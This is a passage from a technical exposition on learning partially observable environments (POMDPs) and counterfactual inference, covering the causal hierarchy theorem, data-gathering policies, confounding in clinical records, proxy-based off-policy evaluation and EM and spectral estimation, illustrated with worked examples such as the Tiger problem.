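| μ | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| μ′ | 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| μ″ | 6 | 0 | 1 |

So μ and μ′ are counterfactually equivalent, and μ″ is not equivalent to either. The problem is worse than with the floating agent, where the data limited the answer to a range. Here the answer is certain in one environment and has a 50% chance of going either way in another.

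### The causal hierarchy theorem

A theorem about SCMs in general suggests that examples like this are typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows Pearl in dividing what an SCM implies into three layers: predictions, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. The third layer consists of the joint probabilities of what would happen under several different interventions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee) places reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, in the second layer.

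For a given SCM, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every other SCM that has the same observed variables and agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. If the third layer collapsed to the second, experiments would be enough to answer every counterfactual question. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the SCMs for which any layer collapses form a set of measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

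Experiments can settle some counterfactuals, such as the safe ones in the floating example. But the theorem shows that, for almost every SCM, they cannot settle all of them.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between the top two layers with a drug trial. Half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The question is whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. In one model, treatment has no effect on anyone, so the answer is certainly no. In the other, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, so the answer is certainly yes. A randomized trial of any size would give the same results under both models.

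Both models are extreme, but a rival can also be close to the original. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) start from a model that can be read as describing patients, half of whom have a good outcome whatever happens and half a bad one. They then take a small fraction ε from each half and change how these patients respond, so that treatment turns a bad outcome into a good one in one group and does the reverse in the other. The changes cancel in every experiment, but the probability that treatment helps a given person rises from 0 to ε. The general proof of the hierarchy theorem also swaps outcomes with a small probability. It works for nearly every SCM because it requires little more than some real randomness in how one variable responds to another.

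The theorem does not automatically apply to POMDPs. It concerns all SCMs over a fixed, finite set of variables, while a POMDP uses the same transition and observation models on every turn. POMDPs are therefore such a small part of the whole that a statement true of almost all SCMs could fail for every POMDP. But the problem is common in POMDPs too. If two actions in the same state both have uncertain outcomes, a modeller can add hidden states that settle both outcomes together, as in μ″, without changing how often either occurs. Ibeling and Icard prove that the lower layers still do not determine the higher ones when the order of the variables is known, as it is for an agent that acts in turns.

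Environments where each action has one certain result are an exception. The joint result of several actions is then certain too, and an agent can learn it by experiment. But a random starting state is enough to bring the problem back. In μ″ only the start is random, and an agent that sees just one outcome per start cannot tell how the two outcomes are linked.

### Any number of states

The rivals so far have had the same number of states as the original, or one more. With no limit on the number of states, there are far more rivals. One is the deterministic version from Armstrong's theorem, which has all the randomness in its starting state and always fits over any finite number of turns.

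That version preserves the counterfactuals, but a modeller can alter them by changing the probabilities of the starting states. In the deterministic version of μ, the four possible pairs of outcomes each have probability 1/4. Suppose the modeller raises the probabilities of the pairs (s⁰⁰, s¹⁰) and (s⁰¹, s¹¹) by δ and lowers the other two by δ. Each action still leads to each of its outcomes half the time. But given that a⁰ led to s⁰⁰, the probability that a¹ would have led to s¹⁰ is now 1/2 + 2δ, which can take any value from 0 to 1. A designer can therefore choose any value for this counterfactual probability and build a sufficiently large model that has it and still predicts perfectly.

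This seems to conflict with theorems showing that an agent can recover the parameters of a POMDP from data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a candidate model explains the data nearly as well as the true model does, its transition and observation probabilities can differ from the true ones by only a bounded amount, once the states are relabeled to match. The bound also depends on the policy that collected the data.

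There is no conflict, because the theorem compares the true model only with candidates that have the same set of states, and makes further assumptions about the true model. In the basic version:

- there are no more hidden states than possible observations, and different beliefs about the state always lead to different predictions of the next observation;
- every action's transition matrix is invertible, so no action erases information about where the agent was;
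- the policy tries every action after every observation, and under it the environment keeps returning to every state.

A second version allows more states than observations. Zhang and colleagues state that, without conditions that make the parameters identifiable, different models can give the same distribution over everything the agent records.

The result is like the fact that only one straight line passes through two points. That fact is useful to someone who knows that the answer is a straight line, but countless curves pass through the same points. Armstrong's deterministic construction is like one of those curves. The last condition excludes it because its turn counter only goes up, so the environment never returns to an earlier state.

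The floating POMDPs fail the first condition because they have three states and only two possible readings. Their reset action also fails the second, since it sends every position to the same place. The 2026 survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same kind of requirement more generally. It calls POMDPs most tractable when different hidden states produce distinguishable observations, so that an algorithm can learn to infer the state from them.

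*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* makes weaker assumptions and gets a weaker result. It builds a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future, where each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future. The assumptions ensure that the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of hidden states. Both floating POMDPs meet this requirement, but the method can recover the transitions only between groups of aliased states.

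The environment μ″ does not meet this condition. Its two starting states are equally likely before the agent acts, whatever the past, so the table does not show that there are two. An assumption about rank can therefore rule out μ″ even though no observation is evidence against it.

Even a theorem that recovers T and O perfectly settles only the fresh-noise counterfactuals, because T gives the probabilities for each action separately.

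### What can break a tie

More single runs will not help an agent decide between equivalent environments, but it may be able to if it can *rewind*, returning to the same hidden state to try a second future. In the floating example, someone with a simulator could save its state after the first float′, let the agent float and sense, then restore that state and let the agent float and sense again with new random draws. Both readings would be 1 in 18.9% of these double runs in the first POMDP and 18.3% in the second. Single runs would not show this difference, and it would take roughly 16,000 double runs for it to reach two standard errors.

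Rewinding can distinguish even environments that are counterfactually equivalent. If the agent goes back to the start and repeats a⁰, the outcome changes half the time in μ but never in μ′, where it was settled before the agent acted. Rewinding can distinguish the two because it reveals when the outcome was randomly determined, while agents who share all the random draws learn only what the outcomes were.

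Few real environments allow this. Bareinboim and colleagues point out, for example, that no experiment can bring back patients who died untreated and give them the drug.

Armstrong's definition of counterfactual equivalence uses two copies of an agent that share random draws. The copies start together, one takes a⁰ and the other takes a¹, and they compare results. If they ever find s⁰⁰ together with s¹¹, the environment is not μ″. A programmer can set this up by giving two simulations the same random numbers but, as with Ng and Jordan's scenarios, the choice of which number controls which event can create or remove the link in question. The comparison therefore shows how the program works, which is enough if the program is the environment, but it shows nothing about the real links if the program is only a model of something else.

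*Knowledge of the mechanism* can also settle the question, without any special runs. In the family of floating POMDPs above, the agent returns from position 3 to position 1 with probability 0.5q. An engineer who knew from the device's design that this probability was exactly 0.5 could conclude that q = 1 and the answer is 0.461. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that in some sciences, such as molecular biology and Newtonian physics, researchers may know the mechanisms well enough to compute any counterfactual directly. They also warn against reading their theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions that, together with the data, are enough to answer a particular question.

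### Preferring the smaller model

Where none of this is available, an agent could choose the smallest model that fits. This would at least rule out the enormous deterministic alternatives. In Armstrong's example, μ has five states, μ′ and μ″ have six each, and a deterministic version equivalent to μ has eight. An agent following the rule would choose μ and conclude that the outcomes are independent. The case for the rule is that a hidden link requires extra states, and a modeller should have a reason for adding them. Smaller models also have fewer probabilities to estimate, so an agent needs less data to learn them. If a hidden cause matters in several places, it will usually affect some observation, so the small model without it will no longer fit.

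The case against the rule is stronger when the question is counterfactual. The rule doesn't decide between the two floating POMDPs, because each has three states and no two-state model fits their data. Where the rule does favour one model, the result depends on what the modeller counts. μ has the fewest states, but it needs two coin tosses to settle both outcomes, while μ″ needs only one. A modeller who counted coin tosses instead of states would choose μ″ and reach the opposite conclusion about the link.

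The number of hidden states can also be hard to infer from the data. The rank of the table of pasts and futures can be lower than the number of states in the smallest POMDP that produces it, so an agent that uses the rank as its estimate may choose too few states.

The agent also cannot test whether the rule works. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests keeps the probability of accepting it when it is false below a fixed limit, and accepts it when it is true with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. They prove that no assumption strong enough to yield arbitrary counterfactuals from observations and experiments is verifiable, even if the tester gets one result from every conceivable experiment at every step. This result would cover the assumption that the true environment is the smallest one that fits, if that assumption always picked out a single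 model.

An unverifiable assumption may still be true, and knowledge of a particular device may give good grounds for it. But a thousand successful predictions made with a simplicity rule are no evidence that the rule is right about links between outcomes, since μ and μ″ would have produced the same successes. An agent can reasonably use the rule to decide how many hidden states to look for, because a wrong guess about that may eventually lead to wrong predictions. When the agent uses the rule to conclude that two outcomes are independent, it should report the independence as an assumption and not as something it has learned.

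## Gathering the data: which actions, whose records and how many

An agent that could in principle learn the hidden structure of its environment will still fail to learn it if its data come from the wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose drivetrain may be healthy, degraded or close to failure. The robot's controller can't observe the drivetrain's condition directly. On each turn, the controller can run the robot slowly, run it fast or send it for service, and it receives a telemetry reading of normal, vibration, overheating or ambiguous.

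What an agent can learn depends on the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the actions while the data were collected. Suppose the controller always sends an overheating robot for service, and an engineer later asks whether one of these robots would have failed if it had carried on at full speed. The records contain no overheating robot that ran fast. The only evidence comes from robots that were close to failure but happened to give a different reading, and there may be very few of those.

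### What the behaviour policy must do

The policy should try every action after every observation, at least occasionally. Choosing at random achieves this but can lose a lot of reward. In the Tiger problem, an agent that picks at random from listening, opening the left door and opening the right door loses about 30 points per turn, while the best policy earns about 1. An agent that follows the best policy but acts at random on one turn in a hundred earns only about a third of a point less per turn than the best policy. However, it tries each door at random only about once in 300 turns, so it needs a much longer run to learn as much.

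The policy also has to keep returning the environment to every hidden state. The agent in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, and if it gets trapped in one part of the environment, it learns only that part. A longer run helps if the agent returns to some states only rarely. If it can never return to them, it needs restarts or several runs that begin in different states.

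Zhang and colleagues' basic theorem requires that no action erase information about the previous state, but many ordinary actions do, such as opening a door in the Tiger problem. In an appendix, they replace this requirement with a weaker one that the actions only have to meet jointly. A version of the Tiger problem in which the agent hears a report on every turn would meet the weaker requirement, because listening leaves the tiger where it is.

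When there are more hidden states than possible observations, the agent also needs to take actions in the right order. Suppose the robot's telemetry gives only two readings, normal and abnormal. The chance of an abnormal reading is 0.1 for a healthy drivetrain, 0.5 for a degraded one and 0.9 for one close to failure. If half the robots in a warehouse are healthy and half are close to failure, readings will be abnormal half the time. The same is true if all the robots are degraded.

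A second reading can distinguish the two warehouses. If the controller runs each robot slowly between readings, and this leaves the drivetrain unchanged, both readings will be abnormal for 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41% of robots in the mixed warehouse and 0.5² = 25% in the uniform one. But if the controller has every robot serviced between readings, and service always restores the drivetrain, the second reading contains no information about the original condition and doesn't help distinguish the warehouses.

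Zhang and colleagues require at least one sequence of actions that separates all mixtures of states in this way, and a policy that regularly runs such a sequence soon after each of its actions. A sequence that yields m observations can be enough only if |Ω|ᵐ ≥ |S|, where |Ω| is the number of values an observation can take and |S| is the number of states. If an observation can take two values, separating five states therefore requires at least three observations.

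Every pair of states must also differ at least slightly in the readings they produce immediately. Aliased states can make the model impossible to recover, even when longer sequences distinguish them. The floating POMDPs are one example, and Zhang and colleagues prove the result in general.

### Actions that respond to observations

Some estimation methods give wrong answers when the agent lets its observations guide its actions, even though that is a sensible way to explore. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* fills its table of pasts and futures by counting. To estimate the probability of some observations given a sequence of actions, it counts how often those observations occurred among all the times the agent performed that sequence.

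An agent in the Tiger problem might listen once in each round, then open the right door with probability 0.9 if it hears "left" and 0.1 if it hears "right". In 1,000 rounds it hears each report about 500 times, and it opens the right door about 450 times after "left" and 50 times after "right". In the rounds where it opened the right door, it had therefore heard "left" about 90% of the time. The correct probability of hearing "left" is 50%, because opening a door cannot change an earlier report.

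A *blind* policy, which ignores observations when choosing actions, avoids this error. In *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies* (2006), Bowling, McCracken and colleagues pointed out that most methods for learning PSRs relied on them. They offered one correction for when the policy is known and another for when it is not. They then designed exploration policies that respond to observations, and these needed significantly less data.

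Someone who knows the policy can weight each record by one over the probability of the action the agent took. The 450 rounds then count as 450 ÷ 0.9 = 500 and the 50 rounds as 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500, which gives the correct 50%. *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2017) warns that such weights can make the estimates much noisier. Each of the 50 rare rounds counts as ten, so five extra by chance would add 50 to the weighted total. And if the agent had never opened the right door after hearing "right", no weight could make up for the missing rounds.

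Methods that compare models by the probability each assigns to the whole record avoid this problem. If the policy depends only on what is in the record, it multiplies every candidate model's probability by the same factor, which cancels out in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the policy respond to the latest observation, and note that it can also have a limited memory if the modeller treats that memory as part of the state. When there are more states than observations, they assume, mainly to simplify the proof, that the agent chooses each block of actions in advance.

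### How the error falls

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits the error of any candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the true one. For a single long run of n turns, the total error in the candidate's observation probabilities, after matching the states, is at most

C × √(H ÷ n), where H = G + 2d ln(2|Ω|n) + 2 ln(4/δ) + 2.

A bound of the same form, with a different C, holds for the transition probabilities of each action. Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the run is long enough. G is how far the candidate's log-likelihood may fall short of the true model's. C depends on the environment and the policy, and d is the number of free probabilities in the model:

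d = (|A||S| + 1)(|S| − 1) + |S|(|Ω| − 1),

where |A| is the number of actions.

Suppose there are 5 states, 3 actions and 6 observations. Each of the 15 state-action pairs has probabilities for 5 next states, and 4 of these are free because the five must add up to 1. That gives 60 free probabilities. The starting distribution adds 4. Each state also has probabilities for 6 observations, 5 of them free, which adds 25. So d = 60 + 4 + 25 = 89. With 10 states instead of 5, d would be 329.

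For d = 89, a confidence of 95% and a candidate that fits as well as the true model, the formula gives:

| Turns (n) | H | √(H ÷ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,093 | 0.457 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,912 | 0.054 |
| 100,000,000 | 3,732 | 0.006 |

The bound falls roughly as one over the square root of the run's length. Making the run 100 times as long divides the bound by between 8 and 9, rather than by 10, because H grows slowly with n. Almost all of H comes from the number of free probabilities. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% would add only about 22 to H. A poor fit can add more. Over 10,000 turns, a candidate whose log-likelihood is 2,000 below the true model's would nearly double H.

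These figures do not tell an engineer how long to run the agent, because they leave out C. Zhang and colleagues prove only that C grows no faster than a polynomial in certain properties of the environment and policy. Their advice on these properties is still useful:

| What makes the error larger | What may help |
|---|---|
| The policy rarely takes some action after some observation | Choose at random more often, or combine data from different policies |
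| The agent rarely reaches some state | Start runs in different states |
| Different states produce similar readings | Use longer sequences of readings |
| An action nearly erases the previous state | Include other actions that preserve it |

The agent can't calculate the best data-gathering policy in advance, because that policy depends on the model the agent is trying to learn. Zhang and colleagues leave finding a practical method to future work.

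Knowing the mechanism can narrow the set of candidate models without weakening the guarantee, as long as the true model remains in the set. In another example from the same paper, a heating system measures the temperature of the air in a building but not of its walls. The laws of heat flow link the effects of all the heating actions to a few physical quantities, so an engineer only needs to consider models that obey those laws.

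### When the data needed grow exponentially

Theorists have long known that some hidden structures are hard to learn. Mossel and Roch (2006) showed in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* that learning hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions, can be at least as hard as a problem called parity with noise. In this problem, someone secretly picks several positions in a string of bits. The learner has to identify them from many random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in those positions is even or odd, but some of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method can solve this problem.

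The obstacle in that case is computing time. It arises when a transition erases some, but not all, of the information about the previous state. Mossel and Roch gave an algorithm whose running time and data requirements grow only polynomially when transitions are far enough from erasing anything. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions another way to avoid the difficulty when hidden states outnumber observations, by predicting the observations without learning the model's parameters. That helps little with counterfactual questions, because answering them requires the hidden states.

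In 2016 Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy for a POMDP can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A lock that gives no feedback until someone has entered the whole code shows how this can happen. With three buttons and ten presses, there are 59,049 codes to try.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) identifies a large class of POMDPs without this problem. These POMDPs are *weakly revealing*, meaning that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations, either at once or over several steps. The paper's algorithm keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, follows the policy that has the highest expected reward under any of them, and adds the results to its data. The number of samples it needs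 grows only polynomially, even when there are more states than observations, though the computation can still be infeasible.

Their algorithm looks for a good policy, so it can stop trying an action once the data show that the action is bad. An agent that answers counterfactual questions may still need data on that action, because a question about an accident may concern it. Zhang and colleagues use the single-turn version of the weakly revealing condition in their basic theorem, but they aim to recover the model itself.

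When there are more states than observations, this can take exponentially more data. Zhang and colleagues construct POMDPs that meet all the requirements described so far. Half the states are marked, meaning that each produces its own symbol. The other half are ambiguous, because they all produce the same two symbols in slightly different proportions. The two versions of these POMDPs differ slightly in how often each ambiguous state leads to two of the marked ones. These differences cancel almost exactly in every prediction, unless the agent has just seen an unbroken run of ambiguous symbols whose length is about half the number of states. Such runs are extremely rare, because an agent in the ambiguous half stays there for another turn with probability at most 13/16.

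For any run of up to ¼ × (16/13)^(|S|/2 − 2) turns, every estimation method has at least a 3/8 chance of getting the transitions wrong by 1/(256|S|) or more in one of the two versions. This limit is about 5,300 turns with 100 states, 170 million with 200 and 1.8 × 10¹⁷ with 400. No behaviour policy could do better, because every action in these POMDPs has the same effect.

The two versions differ so little that the error would hardly affect predictions, but it can affect the answer to a counterfactual question. If a marked symbol follows an ambiguous one, it can show which ambiguous state the agent had probably been in. The two versions then give slightly different probabilities for what would happen if the agent went back to that state and acted again.

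Zhang and colleagues exclude these cases by also requiring that, over histories of manageable length, the agent's beliefs vary enough to separate every combination of states. If every history left two states equally probable, for example, the data would show only the average of where they lead, even if later observations clearly distinguished them. Under this condition, and if the other properties of the environment and policy stay within polynomial limits, the length of the run needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. The error again falls as √(H ÷ n).

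### Records made by someone who saw more

All these guarantees assume that whoever chose the actions had no relevant information beyond what is in the record. But much of the data available to an agent comes from people, who often had relevant information that was not recorded.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are severely ill and half mildly. Doctors can see which, and they treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. For 2,000 patients the results might be:

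| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 830 (83%) |

If the records leave out severity, an agent sees only the bottom row and would conclude that treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 83% to 63.5%. If the doctors treated everyone, 77.5% would recover (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95), and if they treated no one, 55% would (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9). Treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by 22.5 percentage points, but it looks harmful because the doctors gave it mostly to the patients who were least likely to recover. This is called confounding, and more records of the same kind would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

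The error can be even larger for a counterfactual, such as whether a treated patient who did not recover would have recovered without the treatment. The bottom row suggests a probability of 83%. But 360 of the 365 treated patients who did not recover were severe cases, so the fresh-noise answer is (360 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9) ÷ 365, or 21%.

Comparing models by how probable they make the records does not automatically solve the problem, because the doctors' choices depend on the hidden severity and their policy therefore no longer cancels out of the comparison. The treatment is evidence of severity, raising the probability that a patient's condition is severe from 50% to 90%.

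An agent that chooses the treatments itself can avoid the problem. If it tosses a coin for each patient, the treated and untreated groups will contain the same mix of cases, and their recovery rates will be close to 77.5% and 55%. If it treats patients with a fever more often, it can compare treated and untreated patients who had the same temperature. In Schulte and Poupart's example, an injured hockey player knows about the injury and can allow for it when learning from a shot, but a coach who doesn't know may misjudge how well shooting works.

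Whether records of actions are safe to learn from depends on whether the learner has the same information as whoever acted. Schulte and Poupart note that AlphaGo could safely learn from records of games between Go masters, because the whole state of the game is visible on the board. By the same reasoning, an agent can draw wrong conclusions from its own logs if they omit something its policy used, such as camera images that someone deleted to save space.

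### Using proxies for what the records omit

When experiments are too slow or dangerous, an agent may have to learn from other people's records. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) shows how to estimate the value of a new policy in a POMDP from the records of someone who saw the hidden state. The method treats earlier and current observations as two noisy proxies for that state.

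To see how it works, suppose the clinic took a reading from each patient at an earlier visit and another just before the doctor's decision. Each reading is either "severe" or "mild" and is right 80% of the time. The doctors base their decisions on the true severity, which has not changed between visits, and ignore the readings. The records then show:

| | Earlier reading "severe" | Earlier reading "mild" |
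|---|---|---|
| Treated patients whose current reading is "severe" | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| Treated patients who recovered | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Untreated patients whose current reading is "severe" | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 68.5% | 88.1% |

Among treated patients, the group with fewer "severe" current readings recovers more often because it contains fewer severe cases. The recovery rate and the percentage of "severe" readings both change linearly with the share of severe cases, so the two groups are points on a straight line. Recovery rises by 0.583 percentage points for each percentage point drop in "severe" readings. In the clinic as a whole, 50% of current readings are "severe". Extending the line from 61.5% to 50% gives a recovery rate of 77.5% if everyone were treated. The line for untreated patients gives 55% at the same point. Both figures are correct, even though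 nobody recorded severity itself.

Tennenholtz and colleagues apply their method only to interventional questions, but in this simple case we can also use the lines to answer the counterfactual question. Of the treated patients who did not recover, 79.2% had a current reading of "severe". On the line for untreated patients, 79.2% corresponds to a recovery rate of 21%, the same answer as before.

With more states and turns, matrices replace the lines, and the method multiplies together a correction for each turn. It relies on several assumptions:

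- The two proxies are linked only through the hidden state and the recorded action.
- Whoever made the records acted on the hidden state, and did not also respond to the current reading.
- There are at least as many possible readings as hidden states.
- Earlier readings carry enough information about the current state, which they would not if the state were drawn afresh on every turn.

Weak proxies make the estimate unreliable even when all of this is true. If the clinic's readings were right only 55% of the time, the share of "severe" current readings would differ between the two treated groups by less than 0.4 percentage points, instead of 17. The agent would be extending a line through two points that almost coincide, so a tiny sampling error could change the answer greatly.

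Tennenholtz and colleagues also tested a variant that separates the hidden part of the state from the part in the records, which keeps the matrices smaller. They simulated a doctor whose mood and impression of the patient influenced both the treatment and the reward. In a typical environment, the standard weighting method became more biased as the hidden factors grew more important, and eventually made the new policy look better than the doctor's, while the proxy estimate stayed the same. They also searched for less favourable environments and found one where their own estimate became noisy, and another where the standard method worked well despite the confounding. Each test used ten million simulated histories, although each history had only four turns and the hidden state had only four possible values.

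Later work extends the approach to other kinds of records. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the previous and current observations as proxies in a setting where one party tries to influence another's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) covers actions that are quantities, such as drug doses, and allows the recorded actions to depend on both the hidden state and the observations. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) handles a hidden context that influenced the recorded actions, transitions and rewards. It treats the problem as a POMDP and uses proxies to estimate the rewards a new policy would earn.

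All these methods need someone to judge which variables can serve as proxies. If the records omit severity, that person generally cannot tell from them whether the doctors also looked at the reading, and so has to rely on knowledge of how the clinic works.

### Settling for a range

Without good proxies, an agent can still calculate a range for the recovery rate under each policy. Half the patients in the example went untreated, and with no assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered with treatment. The recovery rate if the doctors treated everyone is therefore between 31.75% and 81.75%. By the same reasoning, the rate if they treated no one is between 41.5% and 91.5%. The ranges overlap, so the agent cannot tell from the records alone which policy is better.

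Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Shi, Zhou and Gu that uses proxies or similar variables to build valid intervals for a policy's value in confounded POMDPs, though these are wider than they would be without confounding. The survey also describes sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on how strong the confounding can be and calculates the range of values consistent with that limit.

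The range is reliable only if the assumed limit is correct. If an analyst assumes that the recovery rates of the two groups of patients would differ by at most 30 percentage points without treatment, the range for the recovery rate if no one were treated becomes 68% to 91.5%. This excludes the true value of 55%. The actual difference is 56 points, because 27% of the patients the doctors chose to treat would have recovered without treatment, compared with 83% of the others. A limit of 60 points gives a range of 53% to 91.5%, which includes the true value but is much wider.

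An agent that can run some experiments can combine the results with existing records. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, call this offline-to-online learning. The agent first learns what it can from existing data, then refines its estimates by acting. In the clinic, a trial that assigned treatment to about 200 patients by coin toss would usually be enough to show that the treatment helps. The doctors' records could not show this without further assumptions, however many records there were.

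## Estimating hidden states, transitions and sensor errors

If an agent could see the hidden states, it could estimate transition probabilities and sensor error rates by counting. In the Tiger problem, for example, it could estimate how accurate listening is by dividing the number of correct reports by the total number of reports. But the agent can't see the tiger, so it has to infer which reports were correct from the same data it uses to estimate the accuracy.

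### Expectation-maximization

The most common method starts with a guess at the whole model and improves it in rounds. Statisticians call this expectation-maximization, or EM. The version for hidden Markov models is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which Leonard Baum and colleagues published in 1970. EM looks for the model with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that makes the recorded observations most probable. Each round has two steps:

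- In the expectation step, the agent assumes that its current model is right and calculates the probability of each hidden state on each turn, given the whole record.
- In the maximization step, it treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the model from them.

Locatelli, Hommersom and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Guided POMDP Learning for Data-Efficient Modeling in Healthcare*, write out both steps for POMDPs. The new transition probability is

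T(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(sₜ = s, sₜ₊₁ = s′ | record) ÷ Σ P(sₜ = s | record)

where both sums are over the turns on which the agent took action a. The expectation step uses later observations as well as earlier ones, so it is the same calculation as the abduction step of a fresh-noise counterfactual.

Suppose an agent listens twice in every round of the Tiger problem. It already knows that listening doesn't move the tiger and that the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and it wants to learn how accurate the reports are. The two reports agree in 74.5% of rounds. The agent first guesses an accuracy of 0.6. Under that guess, two reports that agree are both right with probability 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.692, and otherwise both wrong. If they disagree, exactly one is right. The expected share of correct reports is therefore 0.745 × 0.692 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.643, which becomes the new estimate.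 Repeating the calculation with each new estimate gives 0.697, 0.754, 0.801, 0.829 and 0.842, approaching the true value of 0.85.

The result depends on the first guess. If it is 0.4, the estimates approach 0.15, which gives the same model with the names of the two states swapped. If it is exactly 0.5, the estimates stay there, because reports that are right half the time carry no information about the tiger, so the expected share of correct reports is again 0.5.

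A worse problem in larger models is that EM can stop at a local optimum, a model with a higher likelihood than any similar model but still far from the best. Each round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but Baum's original papers proved only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer raise it. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2015) proved a stronger result under certain conditions. If the first guess is within a certain distance of the truth, which can be large, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until only a small error due to limited data remains. The theorem covers hidden Markov models in which any state can follow any other, which is not the case when the agent listens in the Tiger problem, because the tiger stays where it is.

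An agent usually can't tell whether its first guess was close enough. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, described in the previous section, applies to any model whose likelihood is close to the true model's, but the agent doesn't know the true model's likelihood. It can, however, run EM from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If one run ends with a much higher likelihood than another, the lower run was stuck.

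With very little data, the model with the highest likelihood can be inaccurate. Locatelli and colleagues simulated patients who were healthy, sick or critical, and a clinician who could wait or treat. Their smallest data set had three records of five turns, which gives only 12 transitions for six combinations of state and action. Their method adds "pseudo-counts" to the maximization step, as if the agent had also seen a few transitions of the kind an expert would expect. This cut the error in the transition probabilities from 0.43 to 0.18. With ten records and noisier readings, the error fell only from 0.29 to 0.26, and the model of sick patients' readings became slightly less accurate.

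The "expert" in this test was a set of rules that a program had learned from a larger sample of the same simulated patients, so a real expert with some mistaken ideas might help less. Because the rules predict readings from earlier readings, they give two aliased states identical pseudo-counts and can't help distinguish them.

### From a table of pasts and futures to a model

Spectral methods need no first guess. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* starts from the table of pasts and futures described earlier, which mathematicians call a Hankel matrix. The Tiger problem is small enough to show the whole calculation. For an agent that keeps listening, the part of the table with one past report and one future report is:

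| | Next report "left" | Next report "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Last report "left" | 0.3725 | 0.1275 |
| Last report "right" | 0.1275 | 0.3725 |

The first task is to find the number of hidden states, which under the paper's assumptions equals the rank of the table. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. Longer pasts and futures would not raise it, so there are two hidden states. If the reports were fair coin tosses, all four entries would be 0.25 and the rank would be 1.

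The next task is to build a PSR by factoring the table into one matrix for pasts and one for futures. There are many ways to do this. The simplest here is to use the table itself, H, as the first factor and the identity matrix as the second. The state of the PSR is then the probability of hearing "left" next and the probability of hearing "right", which starts at (0.5, 0.5). To update it after a "left", the agent needs a second table, H_left, with the probability of each past report, then a "left", then each future report. Its rows are (0.30875, 0.06375) and (0.06375, 0.06375). The update matrix is

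M = H⁻¹ H_left, with rows (0.8725, 0.1275) and (−0.1275, 0.1275).

Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by M gives (0.3725, 0.1275), and dividing by the total gives (0.745, 0.255). The PSR therefore correctly predicts a 0.745 chance of another "left" after the first, the same as Bayes' rule gave at the start. But M contains a negative number, so its entries can't all be probabilities.

The last task is to recover the hidden states from M. Any PSR matrix for an action and an observation has the form P O T P⁻¹. Here T is the action's transition matrix, O is a diagonal matrix with the probability of the observation in each state, and P is an unknown change of basis, also called a similarity transform. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so T is the identity matrix and M = P O P⁻¹.

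A matrix of this form has the same eigenvalues as O, whatever P is. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector without changing its direction.) The eigenvalues of M are the solutions of x² − x + 0.1275 = 0, which are 0.85 and 0.15. These are the probabilities of hearing "left" when the tiger is on the left and on the right, respectively, and the agent has found them by counting reports, without seeing the tiger.

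The eigenvectors of M are the columns of P, except for their lengths. Requiring the state probabilities to add up to 1 determines those lengths. The rows of P are then (1.214, −0.214) and (−0.214, 1.214). Multiplying the PSR's prediction (0.745, 0.255) by P gives (0.85, 0.15), the familiar belief after one "left".

### Full-rank actions and groups of states

Most actions change the state, so T doesn't drop out. The algorithm removes T by summing an action's PSR matrices over all observations. Each state's observation probabilities sum to 1, so the total is P T P⁻¹. Multiplying each PSR matrix by the inverse of this total leaves P O P⁻¹.

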